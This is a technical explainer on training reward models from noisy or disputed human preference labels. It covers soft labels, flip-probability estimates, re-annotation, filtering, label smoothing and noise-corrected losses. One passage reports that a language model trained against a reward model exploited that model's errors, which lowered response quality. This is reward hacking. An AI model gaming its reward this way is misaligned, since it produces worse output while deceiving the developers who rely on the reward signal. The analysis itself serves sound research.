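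These models also can't learn the scale of the spread from yes-or-no comparisons, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and add two labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 16% must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

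With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, versions of this method scored 78.4 to 82.1% on RewardBench, while a mean-and-variance model without the thresholds scored 73.2%. The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, so the improvement may come partly from those models' earlier training.

The same experiments compare majority labels with soft labels, which give the share of annotators preferring each response. On RewardBench, the log loss model trained on MultiPref scored 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with soft labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 59.3% with soft labels and 57.1% with majority labels, and soft labels also made its probabilities more accurate. When the training data came from HelpSteer3, soft labels gave better results on both benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref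 models for reinforcement learning and graded the responses with a larger reward model. Training against the majority-label model soon lowered the quality of the responses, which they attribute to the language model exploiting errors in the reward.

Another approach is to train several reward models instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for the share of models that score A above B to match the share of annotators who prefer A. In the worked example, giving a weight of 0.6 to a model that ranks A, B, C and 0.4 to one that ranks B, C, A reproduces all three label shares exactly, which no single set of scores can do. The method doesn't need to know who gave which label. They prove that the number of models needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In their experiments, the ensembles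 had lower error than the best possible single ranking. That is a lenient comparison, because a single ranking predicts 0% or 100% for every pair, whereas a log loss model predicts probabilities in between.

### Noise to average away or information to keep

Fitting one score to everyone's labels makes sense if disagreement is noise around a shared preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, log loss ranks responses by average utility if each annotator's departure from that average is independent across responses and has the same distribution for every response. Careless reading may nearly meet this condition, but a taste for long answers doesn't, because it raises the rewards of all long responses together.

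*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models trained for engagement, offers some support for averaging. Three annotators labeled each pair, and the researchers trained preference models on unanimous pairs only, on all the conflicting labels, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. The models trained on conflicting or random labels still did well on a test set of unanimous pairs, but such a test can't show how they treat comparisons on which people disagree. The paper adds that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

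Asking the same people twice gives stronger evidence of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who judged a pair again chose the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Annotators would repeat their choice 68% of the time if each judgment independently matched their usual preference 80% of the time. Four people with the same usual preference would then split 59% of the time, more often than MultiPref's annotators diverged. The sample is small, and its pairs concern how a model should use its memory of the user, so the rate may not carry over to other comparisons. Still, the result shows that split votes alone don't prove that annotators have different values.

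*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that some annotators have no preference about a pair until someone asks for one. Their answers are then neither mistakes about a settled preference nor evidence of a different one, so a better aggregation rule cannot recover an underlying preference from them.

The case for keeping disagreement rests on comparisons where both choices are reasonable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diversity fail if their last step selects one of several acceptable answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that dataset builders release each annotator's labels, which HelpSteer2's builders did only in a later update. Even *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports large gains from training on clear, verified preferences, questions whether a single reward model can capture the full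 range of what people want.

Disagreement can be noise on some comparisons and a real difference in preferences on others. A trainer can measure the mix by having some annotators label the same pairs twice. If annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, averaging their labels loses little. If they are consistent but differ from one another, a single score can't represent their different preferences, and the individual labels are worth keeping.

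## Finding and handling suspect comparisons

A comparison with a large gradient weight may be mislabeled or merely hard. Telling which requires estimating how likely it is that its label was flipped, and some careful re-annotation.

### The probability that a label is flipped

Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels at random, and the model is calibrated to the preferences they would give on careful judgment. A label with a reward gap of −2 can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred the chosen response (probability 0.119) and recorded it correctly (0.9), or the annotator preferred the other response (0.881) and flipped the label (0.1). The products are 0.107 and 0.088, so the probability of a flip is 0.088/0.195, or 45%. In general, for a flip rate ε, the odds of a flip at a gap of −g are ε · exp(g)/(1 − ε), the same expression as for the ratio of the total weights on flipped and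 correct labels.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 comparisons at each size of gap.

| Size of gap | Misranked comparisons | Flipped labels among them | Intended labels among them | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 73 | 242 | 23% |
| 2 | 195 | 88 | 107 | 45% |
| 4 | 114 | 98 | 16 | 86% |

Dropping every misranked pair from these 3,000 comparisons would remove 259 flipped labels and 365 that the annotators intended. Dropping only the pairs misranked by 4 would remove 98 flipped labels and 16 intended ones. Dropping every misranked pair also harms calibration, because no contrary labels remain to limit the gaps.

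These probabilities depend on what the model is calibrated to. A model trained on the noisy labels may match their frequencies instead of the annotators' careful preferences. For such a model, a gap of −2 means an 82% chance of a flip, because most of the contrary labels it predicts are flips. An overconfident model matches neither, so its gaps can't be converted into probabilities without checking some labels.

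### Re-annotation and what to do with the results

The trainer should score each comparison with a model that hasn't trained on it, because a comparison with a flipped label no longer has a large gradient weight once the model has memorized it. One way is to split the data into five parts, train five reward models that each leave out a different part, and use each model to score the part it left out. All comparisons for a prompt should stay in the same part, or a model may learn a response's score from another comparison that includes it.

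Ranking by gradient weight gives the same order as ranking by reward gap. The gap is more convenient, since the weights at gaps of −6 and −10 differ by less than 0.003. Neither ranking catches every fault. *Patterning in Practice* reports that 2,504 of 77,012 pairs in a public dataset had become identical because the software cut the text off before the end of the prompt. Such a pair has a gap of zero and a weight of 0.5 but no gradient, because both scores always move together. A search for duplicates finds these pairs.

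Next, the trainer draws perhaps 300 comparisons from the top of the ranking and 300 at random, mixes them, and has careful annotators judge them without seeing the old labels or the scores. If 30 of the 300 random labels are wrong, the flip rate is about 10%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The random sample can also reveal flipped labels that never reach the top of the ranking because they match the model's predictions. If labels from the top are wrong about as often as random ones, the top pairs are usually hard pairs that the model gets wrong, not mislabeled ones.

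The new annotators make mistakes too. Suppose the question has one right answer and they also err 10% of the time, independently of the first annotator. For a pair with a reward margin of −2, a new label that disagrees with the first raises the probability that the first was flipped from 45% to 88%, and one that agrees lowers it to 8%. At a margin of −4, the probability is still 40% after a new label agrees, so a third label is worthwhile. When the question is a matter of taste, it is better to ask the first annotator again.

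The results should be broken down by kind of comparison, because a model can be reliable on one kind and poor on another. For example, the new annotators might overturn 80 of 100 suspicious labels on chat but only 15 of 100 on code.

- The code labels are mostly right, so the trainer keeps them. The Go function with one wrong letter would belong here.
- Flipping the remaining suspicious chat labels would leave about 20% of them wrong instead of 80%, though re-annotating them all would be safer.
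- If the annotators had overturned about half of a group, its labels would carry almost no information, and dropping them would cost little.
- Reducing the weight makes sense for groups between these cases, or for groups too small to measure well.

### Flipping or dropping labels on the strength of model scores

Several research groups have relied mostly or entirely on model scores to find and handle suspect comparisons. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the data in a different order. They define a comparison's preference strength as the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's, averaged across the ten models. About 25% of the training comparisons had a negative strength, even though every model had trained on those labels. In one pair with a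 strength near zero, the user requests a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants.

As a check on the measure, GPT-4 labeled validation comparisons that the ten models hadn't trained on. It agreed with 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 comparisons with the lowest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 95.6% among the 500 with the highest strength.

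Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two weakest groups and retraining raised accuracy. They also tried soft labels and margins based on preference strength.

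The GPT-4 result is better evidence of mislabeling than the retraining result. The ensemble contradicts the labels in the two weakest groups, so a model trained on those labels will tend to contradict the ensemble. If the ensemble does better than chance, the new model is likely to do worse than chance, even if some of the labels are correct and the pairs are just hard. GPT-4 agreed with about one in six labels among the 500 weakest pairs, and flipping every label in such a group would make those labels wrong.

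Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, dropped pairs instead of flipping them, though not mainly because they suspected errors. They cut 378,000 public comparisons to about 80,000, mostly by filtering a synthetic set. From that set, they kept the 30% of mathematics and code pairs and the 10% of other pairs whose two responses had the highest average score from an existing reward model.

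They treated the safety data differently. They labeled refusals as preferred for harmful prompts and compliant answers as preferred for harmless ones. An early version of their reward model already ranked most of the ordinary safety pairs correctly, so they removed those and added only adversarial ones, which disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look dangerous. Training on all the adversarial pairs reduced general accuracy on an internal test by more than it improved safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with a negligible loss elsewhere.

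This is the opposite of concentrating on hard examples, because every retained pair had a weight below 0.5 under the earlier model. Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether the discarded labels were wrong. The discarded pairs may have been labeled correctly but produced gradients that conflicted with those from the rest of the data.

The table gives RewardBench scores in percent before and after the whole curation process.

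| Base model and data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 378,000 pairs | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 80,000 pairs | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

The gain was mostly in Chat-Hard, and the Safety score fell for the Llama model. The experiment doesn't isolate the safety filter from the other changes. Each model was trained for two passes through its data, so the larger dataset also meant more than four times as many updates.

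About 5,000 training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, but removing them raised the averages to 93.1 and 94.3. Further filtering and some added pairs raised the scores to 95.5 and 96.8, but Liu and colleagues did not release those models because they couldn't tell whether the gains reflected overfitting to the benchmark.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows that a well-curated dataset can also be large. It used far more data than its predecessor and relied more on human judgment to filter it. Human checks, and language-model judges guided by those checks, cut 40 million pairs to 26 million. Its 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

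### Limiting suspect labels during training

A trainer can also reduce the influence of suspect labels during training, without settling beforehand which ones are wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own error term δ. The model then predicts the recorded preference with probability σ(Δ + δ), so a positive δ can explain a label that the scores contradict. A penalty of λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1, keeps most of the error terms at zero. For a fixed reward gap, the best error term is

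δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

If δ is positive, Δ + δ equals log(1/λ − 1) whatever the gap was, and the gradient weight is exactly λ. If δ is zero, the weight is the usual σ(−Δ), which is then at most λ. The method therefore amounts to a cap:

gradient weight = min(σ(−Δ), λ).

In the earlier batch of 100 comparisons, where 75 pairs have a gap of 2 and 25 have a gap of −2, capping each pair's weight at 0.3 reduces the misranked pairs' share of the total weight from 71% to 46%.

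The cap changes the prediction at which the gradients from opposing labels balance. If 10% of the labels on a pair favor the worse response, a model trained with log loss predicts a 90% preference for the better one, but capping with λ = 0.3 raises the prediction to 97%. This is an improvement if the contrary labels are mistakes. If people really disagree 55 to 45, however, the model trained with the capped loss predicts about 75%, which badly understates the disagreement.

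Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true rewards when wrong labels are rare enough. But the theorem sets λ to a value corresponding to a cap of 1. At that value, every error term is zero and the method is ordinary log loss with bounded rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that the error terms help.

The experiments are more informative. For reward models, the researchers used small networks on three simulated robot tasks, with three kinds of label noise at three levels each. The method beat log loss in 26 of the 27 settings, though the results often overlapped across random seeds. For example, on the Ant task with moderate noise that mostly affected close pairs, robots trained with its reward model achieved 85% of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 67% for log loss.

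The language experiments tested DPO, not separate reward models. With Claude 3 Sonnet as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with error terms beat its starting model in 64.1% of dialogue comparisons and 62.1% of summarization comparisons. Plain DPO reached 59.9% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The method gave a positive error term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, which came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models contradicted about 25% of the labels in the same dataset, so the number of suspect comparisons depends heavily on each method's criterion for flagging them.

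Pan and colleagues proposed a way to use similar responses as evidence about a label. Their method works with labels on single responses and uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total penalty is as small as possible. One set contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predictions. The penalty for a match is the squared distance between the two responses' vectors, which a fixed language model computes, plus the loss between the label and the prediction.

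Suppose a response is labeled "harmful", but the model predicts that it and all its close neighbors are harmless. The method penalizes matching the label to a nearby prediction, because the two disagree, and to a distant "harmful" prediction, because the texts differ. It has to match only a fraction κ of the data, so it can leave this label out. The model then trains on the matched labels, and the matching changes as the model's predictions improve. The best κ was close to one minus the flip rate.

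The researchers flipped labels in the training data, left the test data unchanged, and measured R², the share of variation in the test ratings that the model explains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Partial matching without text distance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.450 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.772 |

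Most of the improvement comes from leaving labels out, and the text distance adds a little more. The gains over the best competing method are small on two of the three datasets. The models were small networks on top of fixed vectors from an existing reward model, and they weren't trained on pairs with log loss. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if annotators overrate every long answer, a long answer's wrong rating will match those of its neighbors.

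### Weights based on trusted data

Another way to judge a label is to measure how training on it affects performance on other data. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) keep log loss but multiply each comparison's loss by a learned weight. They choose the weights so that the trained model has a low loss on a small set of trusted comparisons.

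In a single training step with learning rate η, a small increase in a comparison's weight lowers the trusted set's loss at a rate of η times the dot product of the comparison's gradient and the trusted set's gradient. The learned weight therefore rises when training on the comparison reduces the trusted set's loss, and falls when it increases that loss. A hard pair with a correct label can gain weight while a pair with a flipped label loses it, even if both have a gradient weight of 0.9.

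Driss and colleagues calculate the effect of each weight through an entire run or long segments of it, adjust the weights, and train again. A single step is a poor guide to the result of a whole run, and a version that calculated effects only one step ahead did much worse.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different language models. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and code, labeled by programs or qualified annotators. On separate test comparisons of the same kind, the learned weights reduced log loss from 0.663 for the unweighted model to 0.557. The unweighted model was barely better than one that always gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, which has a loss of 0.693. In a comparison with methods that select the most useful examples, learned weights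 reached a loss of 0.578 and the best selection method reached 0.619.

Some of this gain probably comes from favoring relevant comparisons instead of removing wrong labels. A more direct test of bad labels used 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Adding them to the human data harmed the unweighted model, especially when they made up a large share. Learning the weights restored performance in almost all cases and lowered the bots' weights.

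Learned weights also helped with labels from a language model. When all comparisons had equal weight, adding 110,000 labeled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 labeled by humans gave no improvement over the human data alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone.

The trusted set can be small. With a fixed number of science and code comparisons, reserving 250 for choosing the weights and training on the rest worked best. Weights learned with the small model also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A simple formula that predicts a comparison's weight from its text extended the method to comparisons not used to learn the weights.

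*Patterning in Practice* uses a related calculation to correct a bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers sample many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model. Across these versions, they measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. These measurements, called susceptibilities, predict how each benchmark loss would change if the pair had more weight in training. The researchers then retrain with pair weights that should raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

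For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points. The method swapped the labels of 5.3% of the pairs. It swaps a label when the reversed pair should help counter the style bias, so a swap is not evidence that the annotator made a mistake. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

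Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, they could look for the pairs behind an unwanted side effect. On safe prompts that a model should answer, accuracy on easy pairs had fallen by 44 points. They suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13 points without weakening the correction for style. The weights also worked on Gemma models of other sizes, but computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, which would cost most developers far more than re-annotating a few hundred pairs.

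### Filters can confirm a model's biases

A serious objection to filtering by the model's own scores is that it removes the labels that could correct the model. The annotators in the earlier example flip 30% of labels when the better response is shorter, and the reward model trained on their labels gave longer responses a bonus of 1.05 points. In 100 comparisons where the shorter response is better by 0.5 points, the model scores the longer response higher every time, so it disagrees with the 70 correct labels and agrees with the 30 flipped ones. Dropping every pair where the model disagrees with the label would leave only wrong labels, and flipping the labels on those pairs instead would make all 100 wrong.

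An ensemble doesn't help if all its members learned the same bonus from the same data. A label flipped to match the previous model's prediction only repeats what that model had already learned.

In experiments, filtering has both helped and hurt. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues trained a DPO model, kept only the pairs with a large enough reward gap, and trained again on those. The win rate rose from 57.7% to 62.6% on summarization but fell from 59.9% to 55.1% on dialogue. Driss and colleagues found that when several selection methods kept only a small fraction of the data, they favored comparisons won by the longer response, and test loss rose sharply. Those methods used a trusted set to guide selection, so outside data doesn't completely remove the risk.

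Filtering by model score works best when the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. This is nearly the case when labels are flipped at random and there is enough data for the model to learn the right ranking anyway. If the model and the labels share a bias, only independent evidence can reveal it, such as the result of running the code in a response or an annotator's check of its citations.

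Before dropping suspect comparisons, the trainer can check how their labels differ from those in the rest of the dataset. *Patterning in Practice* notes that the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. If the longer response wins only 30% of the comparisons marked for removal, the filter may be removing mislabeled pairs or the best evidence against a length bias. Re-annotating a sample of the pairs won by the shorter response would show which.

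## Softening or correcting the labels

Instead of flipping or dropping suspect comparisons, a trainer can keep them all and change the target that log loss fits. A recorded preference normally has a target of 1, which asks the model to predict it with certainty. With a target of t, the loss is

−t · log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) · log σ(−Δ),

and the gradient weight is t − σ(Δ). The pull on the gap stops when the predicted probability equals the target. A target of 1 gives the usual weight, 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ).

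### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers every target of 1 to 1 − ε and raises every target of 0 to ε. The weight becomes

σ(−Δ) − ε.

The weight reaches zero at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The weight is negative beyond that gap, so training narrows it. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite best gap, whereas plain log loss would keep widening the gap without limit.

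In a 2023 note, Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO on noisy preferences and called it conservative DPO. But smoothing hardly reduces the gradient weight of a flipped label. At a gap of −4, with ε = 0.1, the weight falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. The weight of a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 2 falls by a much larger proportion, from 0.12 to 0.02. Suppose the model scores the better response 2 points above the worse one in each of 100 comparisons, and 10 of the labels are flipped. The flipped labels have 45% of the total weight under log loss and 82% under smoothing.

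Smoothing also shrinks gaps that flipped labels have already shrunk, because on average, smoothing by ε changes the loss exactly as flipping a random share ε of the labels would. If careful annotators all agree but 10% of labels are flipped, log loss is lowest at a prediction of 90%. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, it is lowest at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In the earlier example where flips wrongly put B above A, smoothing makes the error slightly larger, with A 1.44 points above C and B 1.73 above C.

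Smoothing limits the damage from memorization. Once the network has fitted a flipped label with a reward gap of 2.2, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss.

### Removing the bias from random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals the log loss on the correct labels. Writing ℓ(Δ) for log loss, their noise-corrected loss is

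[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check this, let Δ be the gap in favor of the better response. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives the loss above, and flipped with probability ε, which swaps Δ and −Δ in that loss. Averaging over the two cases cancels the ℓ(−Δ) terms and leaves ℓ(Δ) with a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

The gradient weight is

σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

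This weight corresponds to a target above 1. With ε = 0.1, the target is 1.125 for the recorded preference and −0.125 for its opposite. Neither is a valid probability, but if 90% of labels are correct, the better response's average target is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.

Chowdhury and colleagues take the assumption of random flips from work on ordinary yes-or-no classification, including a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and others. Reward modeling had its own precedent. The assumption in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that people answer at random 10% of the time amounts to a flip rate of 5%, since half of all random answers are right. The 2017 paper leaves the target at 1 and adds the noise to the prediction, which becomes 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05. For a general flip rate, the weight is

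σ(−Δ) · (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε].

The table compares the weights at ε = 0.1.

| Reward gap Δ | Log loss | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected loss | Noise added to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 |

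Adding noise to the prediction is the only one of these changes that sharply reduces the weight on a badly misranked pair. The weight peaks at 0.5, at a gap of −1.1, and then falls, because a label that the scores strongly contradict is probably a flip. Flipped labels still have the same share of the total weight as under the noise-corrected loss, which is 31% in the example of 100 comparisons. The noise-corrected loss reaches that share by raising the weight on every pair by the same amount, which adds more total weight to the correct labels because they are the majority. The gradients also cancel at the same prediction under both losses for any given split of labels.

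At wide gaps, label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss push in opposite directions, even with the same ε. Label smoothing simplifies to ℓ(Δ) + εΔ, which penalizes wide gaps. The noise-corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε), so with ε = 0.1 it subtracts 0.125 for every unit of gap and has no lower bound.

If a network can fit every label individually, nothing balances the constant push of the noise-corrected loss. The score gaps between responses would then keep growing at a steady rate, rather than ever more slowly as they do under log loss. A trainer would need to stop early or limit the scores, and Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes bounded scores.

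Removing the bias also makes the loss noisier. For a given comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues' formula puts the variance of the corrected loss across random flips at ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)². At a gap of 2 and a flip rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.75, about six times the average loss of 0.127. At the same gap and a flip rate of 40%, it is 4.9. They also prove that their method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, which is the same factor as before, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information.

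### Smoothing and correction in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on a task of writing positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to supply the true rewards and flipped labels with 40% probability. In one set of runs they trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning, and in another they used DPO. With clean labels, both methods reached a mean true reward of 0.99. The table gives the mean true reward with noisy labels.

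| Loss | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The researchers conclude that smoothing doesn't mitigate the noise, and say the same is true for reward models. Their reward-model result contradicts this, since smoothing recovered over 40% of the reward lost to flipped labels. The three losses also produce scores on different scales. Unless the trainer rescales them, this changes how strongly the reinforcement learning penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, which may explain part of the difference.

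They also ran DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding label flips. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the win rate improved on the starting model's by 45.8% with log loss, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the corrected loss. They chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best of four values for the corrected loss, and used the same value for smoothing without tuning it separately.

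Xie and colleagues found that smoothing hurt conventional reward models. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 when training on Unified-Feedback lowered the Gemma model's RewardBench average from 72.25 to 69.95. Its scores fell in every category, most of all in Reasoning, from 75.41 to 72.28. The Llama model's average fell from 75.24 to 74.39, or from 74.70 if the printed baseline average is wrong, but its Reasoning score rose from 71.70 to 72.52.

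Xie and colleagues explain that smoothing weakens every gradient, including the already weak gradients of pairs with a small representation distance. The rise in Llama's Reasoning score doesn't fit this explanation well. The results of combining smoothing with NormBT, which compensates for representation distance, support it better. With both, the Gemma model averaged 73.46, almost the same as the 73.57 for NormBT alone. Their check with five random seeds didn't include smoothing, so the small drop for Llama could be chance. They acknowledge that smoothing can help calibration, which RewardBench doesn't measure.

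### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer A to B, and randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers A's share to 74%. The table shows where the prediction settles for different assumed values of ε.

| Assumed ε | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% |
| 5% | 72% | 77% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | no balance, so the gap grows without limit |

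If the assumed flip rate ε is too low, the noise-corrected loss still improves on log loss. If ε is too high, the model becomes overconfident, and once ε exceeds the minority's share of the labels, the reward gap grows without limit. This happens at a lower ε on clear questions. If 99% of careful annotators would prefer A and the true flip rate is 10%, B gets 10.8% of the labels, so assuming a rate of 11% is enough to cause it. Setting ε too high is less dangerous with smoothing, which only makes predictions less confident, until at ε = 50% the model has nothing to learn from the labels.

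Setting ε from the published noise rates of 20 to 40% is risky, because those rates include real disagreement and the correction would treat a minority's opinions as mistakes. For example, if 30% of people prefer B to A and no labels are flipped, the noise-corrected loss with ε = 0.2 raises the predicted probability that a person prefers A from 70% to 83%.

The blind re-annotation described earlier gives a better estimate. But with 30 wrong labels out of 300, the uncertainty range for the constant push is still 0.08 to 0.18.

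### Soft labels from annotators' grades

Label smoothing gives every comparison the same target, although annotators often record how sure they are. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use these confidence ratings as soft labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They note that the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded comparisons with weaker preferences.

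On a five-level scale, "better" has a target of 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. A pair labeled "slightly better" pulls the gap towards ln 3, about 1.1. If the gap is already 2, the weight is −0.13, so the label narrows the gap. A tie pulls the gap towards zero. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had already used a target of 0.5 for ties and left out pairs that annotators said they couldn't compare.

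Liu and colleagues assume that a response's target, averaged across annotators, equals the share of the population that prefers it. Because the weight t − σ(Δ) is linear in the target t, the average gradient is then the same as with yes-or-no labels, but individual gradients can vary less around that average.

- With yes-or-no labels, 80% of targets are 1 and 20% are 0, which gives a variance of 0.16.
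- If annotators can also report a tie, 60% of targets might be 1 and 40% might be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06.
- With five levels, 20% might be 1 and 80% might be 0.75, for a variance of 0.01.

The gradient weight has the same variance as the target. In this example, the average gradient weight over 38 three-level labels or 6 five-level labels would therefore vary as little as the average over 100 yes-or-no labels. These are favorable cases. If annotators use only the two extremes of a five-level scale, the extra levels don't reduce the variance.

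Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. In their experiments, finer grades gave higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar test data. Including a certain proportion of ties also helped when the total number of comparisons was fixed.

The assumption about averages is the weak point, because an annotator who marks "slightly better" is usually reporting a mild personal preference, not estimating that 75% of people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest stating the 75% figure in the annotation guidelines. They defend the averaging with Francis Galton's account of a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But averaging can't remove an error that annotators share. If they all mark "slightly better" when only 60%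 of people would agree, the model learns a gap of 1.10 instead of 0.41, however many labels the trainer collects.

### Soft labels from model scores

Reward models can also supply the targets. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets each comparison's target to the sigmoid of its preference strength, which is the reward gap averaged over ten models, as described earlier.

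In one pair from Anthropic's data, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one" and the rejected one gives detailed advice. The preference strength is −5.86, so the target is 0.003, which nearly flips the label. In another pair, the chosen response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one complies. The strength is 9.16, so the target is 0.9999. A pair with a strength near zero gets a target near 0.5.

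The new model therefore learns to imitate the ensemble, and a recorded label affects it only by influencing the ten earlier models. Imitating the ensemble can average out mistakes that differ between those models, but the new model also copies any bias they share.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from Llama 2 7B. With log loss, accuracy on Anthropic's data peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell significantly, while with soft targets it stayed stable. The log loss model's peak accuracy was higher on the original validation labels, but not on labels from GPT-4 or on comparisons where the two sets of labels agreed. The researchers take this as a sign that the higher peak came from fitting noise.

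They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 Turbo judge 100 responses per test. On harmful prompts, soft targets won 69 times against log loss, tied 24 times and lost 7 times. Flipping suspect labels did almost as well, with 66 wins and 10 losses. On helpfulness, soft targets had 24 wins and 16 losses, and flipping had 20 of each. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, soft targets scored 55.3 against 50 for log loss, but the responses were also 14% longer, so some of that gain may reflect a judge's preference for length.

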